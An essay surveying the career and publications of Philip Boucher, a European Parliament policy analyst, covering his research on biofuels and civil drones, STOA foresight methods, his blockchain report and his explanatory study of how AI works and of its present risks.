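# Philip Boucher: technology foresight and AI policy analysis at the European Parliament

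## Education, research on biofuels and drones, and work at the European Parliament

Philip Boucher is a policy analyst at the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), which is part of the European Parliament. He has written there about science and technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), blockchain and why people oppose new technologies. He took his first degree in AI, wrote a doctorate on the controversy over biofuels, and studied civil drones for the European Commission, the EU's executive, before he moved to the Parliament.

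### Who writes for STOA, and who answers for the text

Members of a parliament vote on gene editing, 5G masts and machine learning, but few of them have studied any of these. The European Parliament's entry in the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a directory from EPTA, the network of bodies that advise Europe's parliaments on technology, gives this as the reason the Parliament has its own advisers. Legislators need independent, readable information that covers risks and ethical questions as well as opportunities. The Parliament adopted a report on the matter in October 1985 and launched Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) in 1987.

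The name STOA refers to both a panel of elected members and the Scientific Foresight Unit, the EPRS staff who serve it. The panel, now formally the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, had four chairs and 23 other members when STOA (2024) described it. Its members set the priorities and carry the political responsibility. According to STOA (2014), they meet monthly in Strasbourg to discuss future projects and the results of finished ones.

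Most of STOA's output is technology assessment, which studies a technology's likely effects on society to inform public decisions. A smaller part is scientific foresight, which uses scenarios of possible technological futures to find out what policy-makers could do today. STOA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) reports 17 technology assessment studies and four foresight studies for that year, plus ten short notes whose titles all begin "What if". Outside institutes do part of this work. One is ITAS, a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe, which leads a European group that works for STOA under a framework contract, according to its *Policy advice to the European Parliament*. Boucher wrote as an official in the unit and signed his texts with his own name.

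Boucher's *Artificial intelligence* (2020), his long study for the panel, is background material for members of the Parliament and their staff. Under its standard disclaimer, the author alone is responsible for the content, and readers should not take its opinions for an official position of the Parliament. When Boucher calls a common way of handling public opposition "ineffective", the judgment is therefore his own, and the measures he lists as options for legislators are not proposals of the Parliament.

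### From artificial intelligence to biofuels

Boucher was training as an AI programmer in 2005, shortly before machine learning took over the field. He recalls that in his courses, image and speech recognition still meant writing down what human experts know. A program for finding cats went through a picture pixel by pixel, looked for lines that might be edges, sharpened them into outlines and compared the outlines with templates of cats. Speech programs followed hand-written instructions for picking out the basic sounds of a language from a sound wave. Programs that learn from labelled examples have since replaced most of these methods.

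The preface to Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Technology and Controversy* (2010), describes the rest of his early career. After a BSc in AI and an MSc in pollution and environmental control, both at the University of Manchester, he joined the Tyndall Centre for Climate Change Research, where he divided a year between two projects. One measured the environmental impact of cultural events, including a carbon audit of the Futuresonic festival in April 2007. The other used focus groups to find out what people thought of carbon capture and storage, a method he used again in his research on drones. He then did his doctorate at Manchester Business School, and his thesis is dated 12 November 2010.

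Boucher had planned to look for indicators of the social and environmental sustainability of imported biofuels, but during the first year his attention moved to the controversy over them. British regulations had supported biofuels on the promise of benefits for the environment, rural economies and fuel security. Critics then raised concerns about food prices and land use, particularly outside Europe, and a relatively obscure technology became controversial. Boucher studied how the fuels and the controversy shaped each other.

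He found the existing frameworks inadequate for this and turned to critical realism, a philosophy of science which holds that things exist and have effects whatever people say about them, but that our knowledge of them is a social product. This let him treat both the physical fuels and the talk about them as having effects. He distinguished between the object, the name people give it, and the meaning they attach to it. A mismatch between any two of these can start a controversy.

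Boucher then applied critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts and images present their subject, to material from eight sources. These were the UK government, the campaign group Biofuelwatch, Oxfam, Greenpeace with its partners, the National Farmers' Union, the carmaker Saab, the fuel company Greenergy, and Supergen, the bioenergy research programme that sponsored his doctorate. He looked at newsletters, pamphlets, a poster of an orang-utan and a Saab video about household waste.

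His main finding concerns the word "biofuel", which covers many combinations of raw material and process, with different effects on land, food and the economy. This variety keeps the argument going, because one organisation can praise biofuels and another condemn them when they have different fuels in mind, and neither is wrong. Some of the organisations responded with more specific terms: Biofuelwatch wrote of "agrofuels", Greenpeace and its partners of "deforestation diesel" and "real green fuels", and the farmers' union distinguished British biofuels from imported ones. Boucher thought that a richer vocabulary could settle some of the disputes, and that regulation could adopt the same distinctions. A certification scheme, for instance, can reward some combinations and restrict others, so the controversy can end up changing which fuels are profitable to make.

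In other disputes, two parties consider the same fuel, made from the same crop by the same process, and still disagree about what it is and does. Boucher judged that new words were unlikely to help there. The distinction has some practical use for people drafting laws, since a better definition helps a lot with the first kind of dispute but little with the second. He was still concerned about umbrella terms ten years later, when he wrote that the term "AI" had become an obstacle to productive debate.

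### Civil drones and the "killing machines"

The preface also mentions a fellowship that Boucher was about to take up at the Manchester Institute of Innovation Research. An undated biography on an OECD website lists postdoctoral posts at Manchester, Nottingham and the European Commission, in that order and without dates. If the order is chronological, he was at Nottingham sometime between late 2010 and 2014. By October 2014 he was at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, for which he wrote *Civil Drones in Society* (2014). An article published a fortnight later gives his address as the centre's site in Ispra, Italy.

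*Domesticating the Drone* (Boucher, 2014) follows the European Commission's policy to open normal airspace to civil drones, from the first consultation to the final plan. (*Science and Engineering Ethics* published the article online in November 2014, and references to Boucher (2015) under the same title are to the printed version.) The Commission held a hearing with 49 experts in 2009, followed by a high-level conference and then five workshops in 2011 and 2012. A steering group of industry and public bodies turned the results into a roadmap in June 2013.

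Boucher found three reasons in the documents for wanting civil drones: they could do useful jobs, they could bring economic growth, and they would help the military drone sector. The third reason was explicit. The report of the 2009 hearing noted that military sales alone would not recover the high development costs, and the conference called for military representatives to be involved from the outset. Boucher found the same thinking elsewhere. Britain's Ministry of Defence expected breakthroughs in the civil sector to pass quickly into military use, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition in which hobbyists designed a surveillance drone that had to fit in a soldier's rucksack.

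According to the roadmap's annex on social issues, citizens knew drones only as "killing machines", if at all, and the solution was to "Give to the citizens a different vision". Under this proposal, promoters would stress humanitarian missions and testing for airborne toxins, and talk less about military and security uses. Parts of the industry had already gone further and were trying to retire the word "drone". This backfired when one chief executive begged a journalist not to use the word and the journalist opened the article with the plea.

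Boucher objected that the planners gave each other one set of reasons and intended to give everybody else a shorter set. He took no position on combat drones or on whether civil research should serve military ends. He judged the planners' approach against "responsible research and innovation", a principle the Commission had written into Horizon 2020, its €80 billion research programme. He read the principle as requiring developers to be open about their purposes and to talk to citizens early. He also read it as requiring that citizens know what a technology is for before anyone can hold them jointly responsible for it. Several Commission services had guided the steering group, so Boucher, then a Commission researcher, was applying the Commission's own standard to work it had helped guide.

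He also thought the strategy might fail to achieve its own aims. It rested on guesses, since the consultation had heard from experts but no ordinary citizens. Nobody in Europe had checked whether people really saw drones as killing machines, whether films were to blame, or whether this would turn them against civil drones. Trying to disguise the military link could also draw attention to both the link and the disguise. His evidence for this last point was thin, consisting of a few press anecdotes about the word "drone" from an industry campaign that differed from the one in the roadmap.

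This led him to a distinction between acceptance and acceptability that he kept using. Acceptance means that people agree to a technology as it is. Acceptability is a quality a technology gains when developers shape it together with the people who will live with it. Boucher wanted the "burden of acceptability" to move from the citizen to the technology.

A year later, Boucher (2015) reported in *‘You Wouldn’t have Your Granny Using Them’* on four focus groups of about eight citizens each, three in Manchester and one in Milan, held in September 2014. Participants learned the subject only after the session had begun, so they could not read up on it, and people with strong views had no special reason to come. The facilitator avoided leading questions and mostly asked what came to mind. He presented texts, pictures and videos in stages, covering the uses of drones, their economic promise, their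 military connection and their cameras.

When participants in the four sessions gave their first impressions, they mentioned military drones only three times. Two of the mentions were neutral, and the third noted that other people objected to them. Participants did remember a video of a drone delivering parcels, and a football match that ended in violence after somebody used a drone to fly a political flag over the pitch. Military and police uses were among the most popular applications. Hobby flying was the least popular, and many participants also dismissed parcel delivery as frivolous. They often cared more about who was flying the drone than about what it was doing.

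Participants instead feared skies full of drones, with stalkers, burglars and terrorists hidden in the traffic, and suspected that a few worthy uses would lead to many trivial ones. Several, all in the British groups, said that closed-circuit cameras had already taken their privacy, and that being reminded of it would bother them more than being watched. The well-meant proposal that drones should flash and beep while filming would give them just such a reminder. Boucher thought much of this sounded like resignation, which a survey could easily record as acceptance.

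Boucher acknowledged that the four groups did not represent the wider public, and that his material on military drones left out the ethical arguments against them, which may have made approval easier. Within those limits, the result counts against the roadmap, which included plans for a campaign to correct a belief that these participants did not hold. The result is also more of a problem for his 2014 article than he admits. He had warned there that playing down the military link could provoke opposition, but nobody in the groups objected to the link when the facilitator explained it. Honesty is still a reason to be open about the link, but these sessions did not support his forecast of a backlash.

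Participants in the groups wanted licences for pilots, registration of every device and compulsory insurance, roughly the rules for cars, and some wanted to ban private ownership of drones altogether. A developer who met these demands to make drones acceptable would satisfy most of the participants but put an end to the hobby communities whose open sharing of designs Boucher had described with some warmth the year before.

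### The knowledge deficit model

In the focus-group article of November 2015, Boucher's address is still the Joint Research Centre, by then its foresight unit in Brussels. Boucher was writing for STOA by March 2018, when it published Boucher's *What if all technologies were inherently social?* (2018). Boucher moved to the Parliament sometime between those dates.

Boucher kept using the drone strategy as an example when he moved to the European Parliament. In *What if we could design better technologies through dialogue?*, Boucher (2019) went through three stock explanations of why people oppose a technology. The first is that they are "luddites", who reject technology on principle. The second is that they are "NIMBYs" (from "not in my back yard"), who like wind power but want the turbines somewhere else. The third, known as the knowledge deficit model, is that they do not understand the technology.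 The first two explanations leave officials with little to do except complain, while the third gives them a plan, which is to explain how the technology works and what good it will bring. Boucher thinks the third appeals most where officials expect opposition and have little desire to change course.

Boucher makes two objections to the model, most concisely in the 2020 study. He argues that it is inaccurate, because opposition more often comes from a lack of meaningful engagement and control than from misunderstanding. He also argues that it is ineffective, because people who repeatedly hear the good news without the problems lose trust and harden their opposition. For support, he cites his own 2019 note, which refers in general terms to studies of energy infrastructure and genetically modified crops. Neither text for the Parliament adds new data, so the evidence comes from those older studies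 and his drone research.

The drone groups fit the first objection fairly well. Participants' fears of a stalker with a camera, or of delivery drivers losing their jobs, were not mistakes about how a drone works, and they said repeatedly that they had no say in what was coming. The groups also give some support to the second objection. Boucher had shown them promotional comparisons from Commission documents, which likened civil drones to the internet and the iPod to suggest jobs and growth. Participants instead pictured drones everywhere, doubted the jobs, and came away more uneasy.

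Still, informing people about a technology sometimes makes them view it more favourably, as its promoters hope. In a UK government public dialogue on drones, participants often began with little or no knowledge of commercial uses and with somewhat negative associations, such as surveillance, accidents, misuse and fear of the unknown. Many admitted that the media had driven their views. They tended to become more positive as they learnt more, partly because they found out how many commercial and public uses there were. This is more or less what the deficit model predicts when people are given knowledge they lacked.

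Boucher partly concedes this, writing that genuine acceptance depends on a sound understanding of the technology, provided that it covers the expected harms as well as the benefits. He objects to information that is one-sided, comes from a source people distrust, or replaces listening to them. In the British workshops, people also talked and were heard, so we cannot tell how much of the change came from the facts and how much from the way they were treated. Still, "inaccurate" seems too strong as a general verdict on the deficit model. Ignorance played a part in Britain, and a deficit model that claimed to explain only some of the opposition would fit this evidence reasonably well.

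The remaining difference between the two sides is whether the public's answer can change the plan. An information campaign succeeds when people agree to the drone, windfarm or algorithm as it stands. The dialogue Boucher recommends must begin while the design is still open, and he repeats the advice of an earlier STOA study on low-carbon energy that the results of such dialogue "can and should have a tangible impact on development plans". He considered this advice relevant to other controversial technologies, including AI. In his terms, a developer who has already fixed the design is still asking for acceptance, however many meetings it holds.

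### Since 2020

STOA's study of AI, published in June 2020, lists Boucher as a member of the Scientific Foresight Unit. There is little information about his career after that. A biography he supplied for a meeting of the OECD's Global Parliamentary Network, a forum for legislators and their staff, describes him as a policy analyst at EPRS and a parliamentary official. The meeting may have been part of a programme of activities on AI that STOA completed with the network in 2021, but nothing ties the biography to that year. Simple searches on his name found no later post or publication. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the Parliament keeps its own author index, and it remains unclear whether he still works there.

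## Foresight on blockchain and the social effects of technology

Officials can hold the early dialogue Boucher recommended only if they notice a technology in time. STOA had been experimenting with a method for noticing technologies in time since early 2015. Boucher presented the work at a conference in September 2016. He was on the Parliament's staff by then, so he must have left the Commission within ten months of his article on the drone focus groups.

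### From imagined futures to present choices

The method came from Van Woensel and Vrščaj (2015), who introduced it as a six-step framework. The STOA panel discussed it in January 2015. In *Socio-Technical Futures for Parliamentary Research*, Boucher (2016) described it as experimental, with a horizon of 30 to 50 years.

Staff first pick a topic that might disrupt society, then scan for current and coming developments. Next, technical experts, social scientists and stakeholders brainstorm about the effects. They use a checklist called STEEPED (social, technological, economic, environmental, political, ethical and demographic) to avoid focusing on a single aspect, such as cost. According to Van Woensel and Joseph (2017), in *Foresight*, these sessions usually produce long lists of hopes and fears, which professional scenario developers help turn into several contrasting futures. In the fifth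 step, "legislative backcasting", staff work back from those futures to what legislators could do now. Finally, they explain the results to members.

STOA tried this out on two subjects. The first was cyber-physical systems, such as robots, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. That pilot helped the Legal Affairs Committee prepare the February 2017 resolution asking the Commission to propose rules on robotics and AI. The second was assistive technologies, which are devices that help people with disabilities. Boucher discussed both pilots in his conference paper, but his role is clearer in the second. He alone wrote the summary, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Assistive technologies for people with disabilities* (2018). The European group led by ITAS did the research, and Boucher's unit managed it.

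The researchers studied blindness, deafness and autism. They compared the rules in Germany, Hungary, Portugal and Sweden, surveyed 373 people, interviewed 12 experts and held a workshop with 25 participants. From this they wrote four scenarios for 2050. In one, Europe is fully inclusive and relies mostly on simple and mid-level devices. In another, medicine has made disability much rarer, but people who remain disabled face open prejudice. In a third, Europeans trust advanced technology to "fix" people, who must then fit in as best they can. In the fourth, many devices are available only to those who can pay privately.

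Advanced technology and inclusion do not always occur together in these futures, and the summary concludes that Europe should promote inclusion without waiting for better devices. It could enforce the UN convention on disability rights, make better use of the more than 60,000 assistive products already in Europe, and train specialists to match people with them. This advice is sensible, but the scenarios are not evidence for it, because their writers chose the outcomes. The survey is better evidence, since over 90% of respondents said that accessible surroundings and an open-minded society were important to them. Boucher warns that the survey's figures for the use of devices may be too high, because it was conducted online and in English, and about 60% of respondents were blind or visually impaired.

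### The blockchain report

*How blockchain technology could change our lives* (Boucher, Nascimento and Kritikos, 2017), which STOA published in February 2017, contains a primer followed by eight two-page briefings, with no scenarios or survey. Susana Nascimento, of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, wrote chapters 6 to 8. Mihalis Kritikos, Boucher's colleague at STOA, wrote the passages on "anticipatory policy-making" that close each chapter. Boucher therefore wrote the primer, most of the first five chapters and most of the conclusions.

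The primer starts with an ordinary ledger. A bank or land registry keeps the list of who owns what, checks that nobody spends the same €5 twice, and decides who may see the list. Strangers can trade because they both trust the keeper. A blockchain does the same job without a keeper. Every user holds a copy of the list, and software checks each new transaction against it. "Miners" bundle valid transactions into a block and compete to solve a mathematical puzzle. The winner adds the block to the chain and collects a reward. If someone later alters an old entry, their copy no longer matches everyone else's.

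Boucher simplifies how blockchains are secured when he writes that a transaction enters the ledger only if all users agree, and that an attacker would have to corrupt every copy at once. Bitcoin does not need unanimity. Its computers follow the valid chain with the most computing work behind it, so somebody with more than half of the mining power can reverse recent payments. Small blockchains are easier to attack this way, and Boucher does say in the voting chapter that security depends on a broad base of users.

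Boucher's first five chapters cover currencies, digital content, patents, voting and smart contracts. Nascimento's cover supply chains, public services and "decentralised autonomous organisations", which run on code instead of managers. Boucher is often sceptical of the claims he reports, such as enthusiasts' suggestion that a blockchain could replace the patent office. An inventor can reduce a document to a short code, known as a hash, and record it publicly to prove that the document existed on that date without revealing its contents. But this doesn't check whether the idea is new or publish the details so that others can improve on them, as a patent office does.

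Boucher is just as firm that the law always ranks above the code of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically, for instance by paying a supplier when goods arrive. He was replying to some enthusiasts who held that the code was the whole contract, so anybody who found a bug could lawfully take the money. Nascimento's last chapter describes the test case, an investment fund called The DAO that raised over €100 million. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in its code to take almost a third of its assets. Its supporters then had to choose between accepting the loss and changing a record they had promised was permanent.

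### Voting without an electoral authority

The voting chapter grew out of a short note, *What if blockchain technology revolutionised voting?* (Boucher, 2016). In the system he describes, voters hold copies of the record of votes. Their software can see whether somebody has voted twice or is not on the register, and nobody can change the total unnoticed. Organisers can build a blockchain for the purpose or "piggyback" on a large one such as Bitcoin's, which may be cheaper and, for a small election, safer. A Danish political party had used blockchain voting internally, and so had shareholders in Estonia. Boucher thought such organisations were the most promising users and saw its use in national elections as a distant possibility.

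Boucher was interested in how blockchain could shift trust. He argued that taking part in an ordinary election reinforces the authority of the state that runs it, whereas a blockchain election "asserts the primacy of the people". But the losers must still accept the result, and few voters could follow the protocol well enough to be sure it was fair.

Boucher defended blockchain voting against concerns about secrecy and coercion by pointing to the faults of paper ballots. British ballot papers carry a code that links them to the electoral register, so voters there already rely on officials not to check how they voted. (The 2016 note had said this of "most national elections"; the report more cautiously names only the UK.) Postal voters can also fill in their ballots with somebody standing over them. The comparison is fair up to a point, but an election held entirely on phones would expose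 every voter to a risk that now falls on those who vote by post. Officials can also destroy paper ballots, while a public blockchain keeps its entries permanently. Boucher warned in May 2017 that future decryption methods might open records encrypted years earlier, though he did not apply the point to votes.

One remedy in the chapter is for a central authority to hand out the pseudonyms under which people vote and keep the list secret. Voters would then depend on officials for their privacy, and Boucher admits that this brings back some centralisation. Kritikos's policy section is brief because European law does not prescribe how member states run political elections, although their voting must respect the principles of universal, equal, free, secret and direct suffrage. Parties and companies can use blockchain for internal votes if they comply with privacy and data protection law.

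### The audience of May 2017

STOA and the Commission's digital department held a workshop on blockchain on 11 May 2017, where the organisers polled people in the room and online. Boucher (2017) reported in *Blockchain stimulates a lively debate at the European Parliament* that 70% of more than 650 participants said the technology required EU action "critically" or "very urgently". He called the result surprising because people in the field kept asking for as little regulation as possible.

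The poll is weak evidence of opinion outside the event, because participants came with an existing interest in blockchain and some of them worked in it. More participants of the same kind would not have helped. Boucher had guarded against this problem in his drone focus groups and noted the uneven sample in the assistive technology survey, but his account of the workshop has no such warning. The answer "critically" is also ambiguous, because a start-up that wanted legal recognition and a critic who wanted a ban could both have chosen it. Participants were more specific about where EU rules fell short, mainly citing taxation, banking and currencies.

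### The "What if...?" notes

On the day of the workshop, STOA also published Boucher's *What if blockchain changed social values?* (2017). It belongs to a series of short notes, most on a single technology, that began in May 2015 with one on delivering shopping by drone. In *‘What if …?’, an EPRS publication on techno-scientific issues for non-experts*, Van Woensel and Garrido-Lestache (2015) set out the format, which covers the technology, expected developments, possible side effects, and what legislators might do. They called the notes "teasers and awareness-raisers", meant to prompt members to ask better questions. Boucher used the format quite freely, and several of his notes are really arguments about technology in general.

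Boucher argues in the blockchain note that a tool is not neutral just because people can use it for good or ill. A bank that designs a ledger makes itself the middleman, and each payment through the ledger confirms that role. Each use of an open blockchain shifts a little power away from middlemen, whatever the user intends. But Boucher adds that banks and governments can build "permissioned" blockchains, in which an authority decides who may read or write. Such a system may use much the same technology and still keep the middleman.

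This qualification weakens the claim that blockchain itself redistributes power. The values seem to come from the rules about who may do what, so a legislator who asks only whether a service "uses blockchain" will not learn what those values are. Boucher had encountered the same problem with the word "biofuel".

Boucher set out the general theory in his March 2018 note on technologies as inherently social. A fishing rod is a stick, a string and a hook until somebody uses it for fishing, and he calls this purpose its "forness". Social groups negotiate what a technology is for. Biofuels, for example, could have become a remedy for insecure energy supplies or rural decline, but climate concerns came to dominate, and people then debated biofuels largely in terms of carbon. A device can also direct its users once it is built. Boucher borrows the philosopher Bruno Latour's example of a car that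 beeps until the driver fastens the seatbelt. He also draws on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's warning that systems designed to deskill factory workers can do the same to teaching, even when the people who adopt them have egalitarian aims.

Boucher's own best example comes from *What if technology helped society become more inclusive?* (2017). When banks replace the buttons on cash machines with touchscreens, blind customers can lose the ability to use them. This can happen without anyone intending it or misusing the machine. Boucher concludes from such cases that regulators should help shape a technology from the start instead of waiting for harm. He acknowledges that the scholars he cites disagree, including about how much weight to give social versus material causes. The theory that designs have social effects also does not settle which effects to want.

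Boucher advocates dialogue with the public in his 2019 note, which criticises the knowledge deficit model. He observes that sales are a fair measure of whether people accept a phone, because those who dislike it can buy another, but people who dislike a local windfarm cannot choose a different one. He wants developers to give people a say where the market does not. He hopes this will win active support for better technologies, rather than just prevent protest.

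In *What if social media were open and connected?*, Boucher (2018) applied similar thinking to a market that exists but works badly. People can change phone company and still call their friends, and they can email anyone, whichever service the recipient uses, but someone who leaves a social media platform loses the whole network. Large platforms therefore keep growing, and unhappy users have little power over them. Boucher proposed "open accounts", which would hold a person's profile, contacts and posts, and "open platforms", which would host the accounts and exchange messages under a common standard, so that even a platform with a single user would be viable.

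Boucher saw the EU's data protection regulation, which entitles people to a portable copy of their data, as a start. By his own account, though, people stay on a platform because their friends are there, and taking a copy of their old photographs elsewhere does not move those friends with them.

The Parliament later tried to legislate for something similar. CERRE's *Horizontal Interoperability of Social Networking Services* (2026) reports that members wanted the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms, to make both messaging services and social networks connect with rivals. The final compromise covered only messaging. In February 2026 the Commission was considering whether to add social networks, and the messaging links with Meta were not yet working. The central analogy also remains unproven. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How social media interoperability could restore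 user choice* points out that expectations still rest on experience with telephones and email, and that nobody knows how far that experience applies to social media.

### What became of the blockchain forecasts

Boucher and colleagues ended their report by predicting that the most revolutionary visions of blockchain would "probably remain no more than visions". This is hard to refute because they did not say which visions they meant or set a deadline, so the report's eight chapters are a better test of their foresight.

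Currencies, the only blockchain use already mature in 2017, became a regulated industry. The EU adopted the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in 2023. By June 2026, according to Euronews' *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit* (2026), MiCA was creating a single European market, and hundreds of firms might have to leave. The workshop audience had named currencies among the areas with the weakest rules, which suggests that the audience was well informed but doesn't show that it was typical.

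The other uses have produced fewer results. The Parliament passed a resolution on blockchains on 3 October 2018, and Baker McKenzie's *European Parliament adopts blockchain resolution* (2018) lists many of the same uses as the report: supply chains, copyright and patents, finance, and less paperwork for citizens. There is no evidence that the report led to the resolution, which was not legislation. In shipping, Maersk and IBM closed their blockchain platform TradeLens in early 2023 because too few companies in the industry would cooperate. No EU country has used a blockchain to let voters count the votes in a national election.

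The report's predictions about middlemen were mixed. Its conclusions warn that the sharing economy had also promised to remove them but had produced "the ultimate middlemen", and that blockchain might do the same. The warning was sound, since MiCA works largely by licensing companies that stand between people and their crypto-assets. A few paragraphs later, the report says that because blockchain displaces intermediaries, governments cannot rely on them to regulate its use and must find other ways. But new intermediaries appeared, and the EU regulated them.

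In one of the report's few dated forecasts, Boucher passed on a suggestion that blockchain would have a real impact on the music industry within 10 to 15 years. That deadline, between 2027 and 2032, has not yet passed.

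## Explaining how AI works and judging its risks

Boucher's main work on AI began with a workshop on 19 October 2017. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish member of the Parliament, had asked STOA to examine whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker opened by presenting long-run measures of human wellbeing, and four speakers from different disciplines then addressed the question about AI. In *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*, Boucher and Lawrie (2017) concluded that any single rational position "would certainly be more nuanced than unbridled optimism or crippling fear". This rules out only the extremes, and they took no side on whether machines could ever have general intelligence, which had divided the panel.

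### The four essays

The speakers turned their talks into essays, which appeared in March 2018 as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018). Boucher managed the collection and wrote its introduction. In Boucher (2018), *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*, he explained that it mixed disciplines because engineers know most about what is technically possible and social scientists about how technology develops in society, but they rarely share a language for settling their disagreements.

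The essays are also available in Spanish as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018). Peter Bentley, a computer scientist, argued that AI improves only when people set it harder problems, design a new structure for each one and test the result exhaustively. He dismissed runaway superintelligence as fiction and wanted regulators to work on safety tests for products such as driverless cars. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, wrote that humanity could gain faster science, treaties that are easier to monitor and a life without compulsory work if it first learned to control powerful AI and manage the politics around it.

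Olle Häggström, a statistician, argued that nobody could rule out superintelligence within the century, and that its goals might conflict with human survival. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher, wanted the EU to draw up a charter on AI and then seek a global one. He also wanted to ban research on autonomous offensive weapons and any research that risked creating machines able to suffer.

A year later Boucher wrote two briefings of his own, one on the technology and one on its consequences. He reworked both into the first three chapters of the June 2020 study. He announced the study in Boucher (2020), *New STOA study on artificial intelligence*, just after the Parliament had voted to set up a special committee on AI.

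### Three waves of AI

Boucher adopts the European Commission's definition of AI, which covers systems that analyse their surroundings and act with some autonomy to achieve a goal. He points out that this includes almost any technique, even imaginary ones, so people can truthfully call AI both high-risk and low-risk. He therefore sorts the techniques into three waves.

The first wave, symbolic AI, consists of rules that experts write and a computer follows step by step. Anyone who understands the subject can read the rules and correct a mistake. The method suits tax calculation, where the law fixes the rules for the year and the inputs are numbers. It suits medicine less well, because even millions of rules would not capture what a doctor knows.

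A diagnosis program might define fever as any temperature above 37 °C. A patient at 37.1 °C then has a fever and one at 36.9 °C does not, though their temperatures hardly differ. Fuzzy logic, a variant of symbolic AI, replaces the yes or no with a "truth value" between 0 and 1. If the value rises evenly from 0 at 36.5 °C to 1 at 38.5 °C, the two patients score 0.3 and 0.2, and the program treats them as similar borderline cases. The program can also take account of the patient's age or the time of day. An expert still has to choose where the scale begins and ends, so fuzzy logic remains first-wave AI.

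In the second wave, machine learning, the program finds its own way of connecting inputs to answers. Boucher's main example is an artificial neural network that recognises cats. The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each neuron in the next layer combines the numbers it receives into a single number and passes it on. It often does this by multiplying each number by a "weight" and adding up the results. People read the final number as "cat" or "not a cat". "Deep" learning means that the network has at least two layers between the first and the last.

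An untrained network gives useless answers. Training compares them with the correct labels, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)². The best value is then 3, and if training starts at *w* = 0, the error starts at 9. The slope of the error is 2(*w* − 3), which is −6 at the start, so raising *w* reduces the error. Gradient descent moves the weight downhill by the slope times a step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6 and the error falls to 5.76.

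At 0.6 the slope is −4.8, so the second step is shorter. It takes the weight to 1.08 and the error to about 3.69. After ten steps the weight is about 2.68 and the error about 0.10. The step size matters a great deal. If it were 1 instead of 0.1, the weight would jump from 0 to 6, where the error is 9 again, and then back to 0, and it would keep alternating between the two.

Boucher explains the same procedure by describing a hiker coming down a mountain in thick fog. The hiker can see one metre in each direction, takes the steepest way down and then looks again. A hiker can reach the valley this way without a map, but one who never climbs may get stuck in a ditch far above it. Engineers therefore repeat the training from different starting points.

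The analogy simplifies how the program chooses a direction. In Boucher's account, it tries a few nearby adjustments, measures the error of each and keeps the best, which would be far too slow for a network with millions of weights. In practice, a method called backpropagation works backwards from the error and uses calculus to find the slope for every weight in a single pass, as if the hiker could feel the tilt of the ground without looking around. Ditches are also less of a problem than the analogy suggests, because a landscape with millions of dimensions usually has some direction that still leads down.

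A low error in training does not guarantee a good program, because a network can memorise its examples. Engineers therefore keep some labelled data back for testing. Even a network that does well on this data may have learned the wrong pattern. Boucher mentions a program that was quite successful at telling wolves from dogs, but did it by checking for snow in the picture.

Some training needs no labels. In Boucher's example, a hundred random networks play chess against each other, and the engineer deletes the worst and combines and mutates the better ones. The engineer can show how the winner's structure led to a particular move, but often cannot explain why that structure plays well.

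He then asks whether such programs understand anything, using word vectors as his example. These represent words by how often they occur in the same contexts and make possible sums like "king − man + woman = queen". He had made the same point in Boucher (2019), *How artificial intelligence works*, where he explained that a program can place "bark" closer to "dog" than to "cat" without knowing what barking is.

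Boucher does not mention the transformer in Chapter 2, though Google researchers had published this network design, the basis of today's large language models, in 2017. He covers machine-written text through predictive typing, suggested email replies and news items assembled from sports results or weather data. Members who relied on the chapter would have learned how networks are trained but not about the design that was about to change the field. The omission also weakens his claim that recent progress owed more to the growing supply of data than to new methods.

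The third wave is speculative AI, which did not exist when he wrote. It includes programs that explain themselves, minds that evolve in a simulation and digital copies of a human brain. In his section on quantum computing, he wrongly claims that a quantum computer could check a trillion possible solutions in one operation. Without clues to narrow the search, the best possible quantum method needs about a million steps, the square root of a trillion.

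### The risks of AI already in use

Boucher begins his account of present risks with underuse, reasoning that nobody would debate AI if it had no benefits. *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019) uses medical records as an example. A country that restricts access to them will develop screening tools more slowly, but may gain public trust and better tools later. He admits that it can be hard to tell, even in hindsight, whether such a restriction was a mistake. In the 2020 study, he also complains that developers put too much effort into chatbots, which he considers one of the less ambitious uses of AI, though most people later first encountered general-purpose AI through them.

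He lists four problems of transparency. First, machine learning is hard to explain, because a decision may rest on millions of calculations that don't correspond to any human argument. Second, companies and campaigners hide things on purpose. A shop can estimate the most that each customer would pay and set individual discounts accordingly, and a political campaign can promise different things to different voters. Third, people may not know whether they are dealing with a machine. Fourth, developers tend to advertise the medical uses of AI and keep quiet about surveillance and weapons. This last problem has more to do with how people behave than with AI itself, and he made the same complaint about the drone planners in 2014.

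He also calls algorithms subjective. A program trained on past hiring decisions develops a "worldview" from them, including any prejudice they contain. Removing ethnicity from the data may not help, because postcodes, languages and schools can reveal it. He is right that consistency makes a biased program look neutral and that one program can repeat its bias across thousands of cases, though "subjective" is a slightly odd word for a program that he thinks experiences nothing. Boucher adds that human judges are biased and opaque too. Societies have courts and norms to deal with them, but often had nothing comparable for algorithms.

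Boucher uses "value alignment" to mean designing AI to respect social values such as privacy. He warns against doing this too rigidly, since people in 2120 may find today's values as outdated as those of 1920 seem now. Safety researchers use the term for the different problem of making a powerful system pursue the goals its designers intended. A system could respect privacy and still pursue goals its designers did not intend.

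Boucher argues that civilian and military AI are too closely connected to separate. The software that stops a drone from hitting other aircraft can also help it find a target. Civilian research increasingly comes before military development, and DARPA funds some of it with later weapons in mind. As he did with drones, he objects mainly to hiding the connection from the public.

Boucher covered work in a separate note, *What if artificial intelligence made work obsolete?* (2020). Estimates of the share of jobs that AI could automate ranged from 14% to 47%. He thought it "reckless" to assume, based on earlier waves of technology, that AI would create as many jobs as it displaced. His example was software that reviews legal texts. Lawyers still have to check its output, but fewer are needed unless lower prices bring in more clients.

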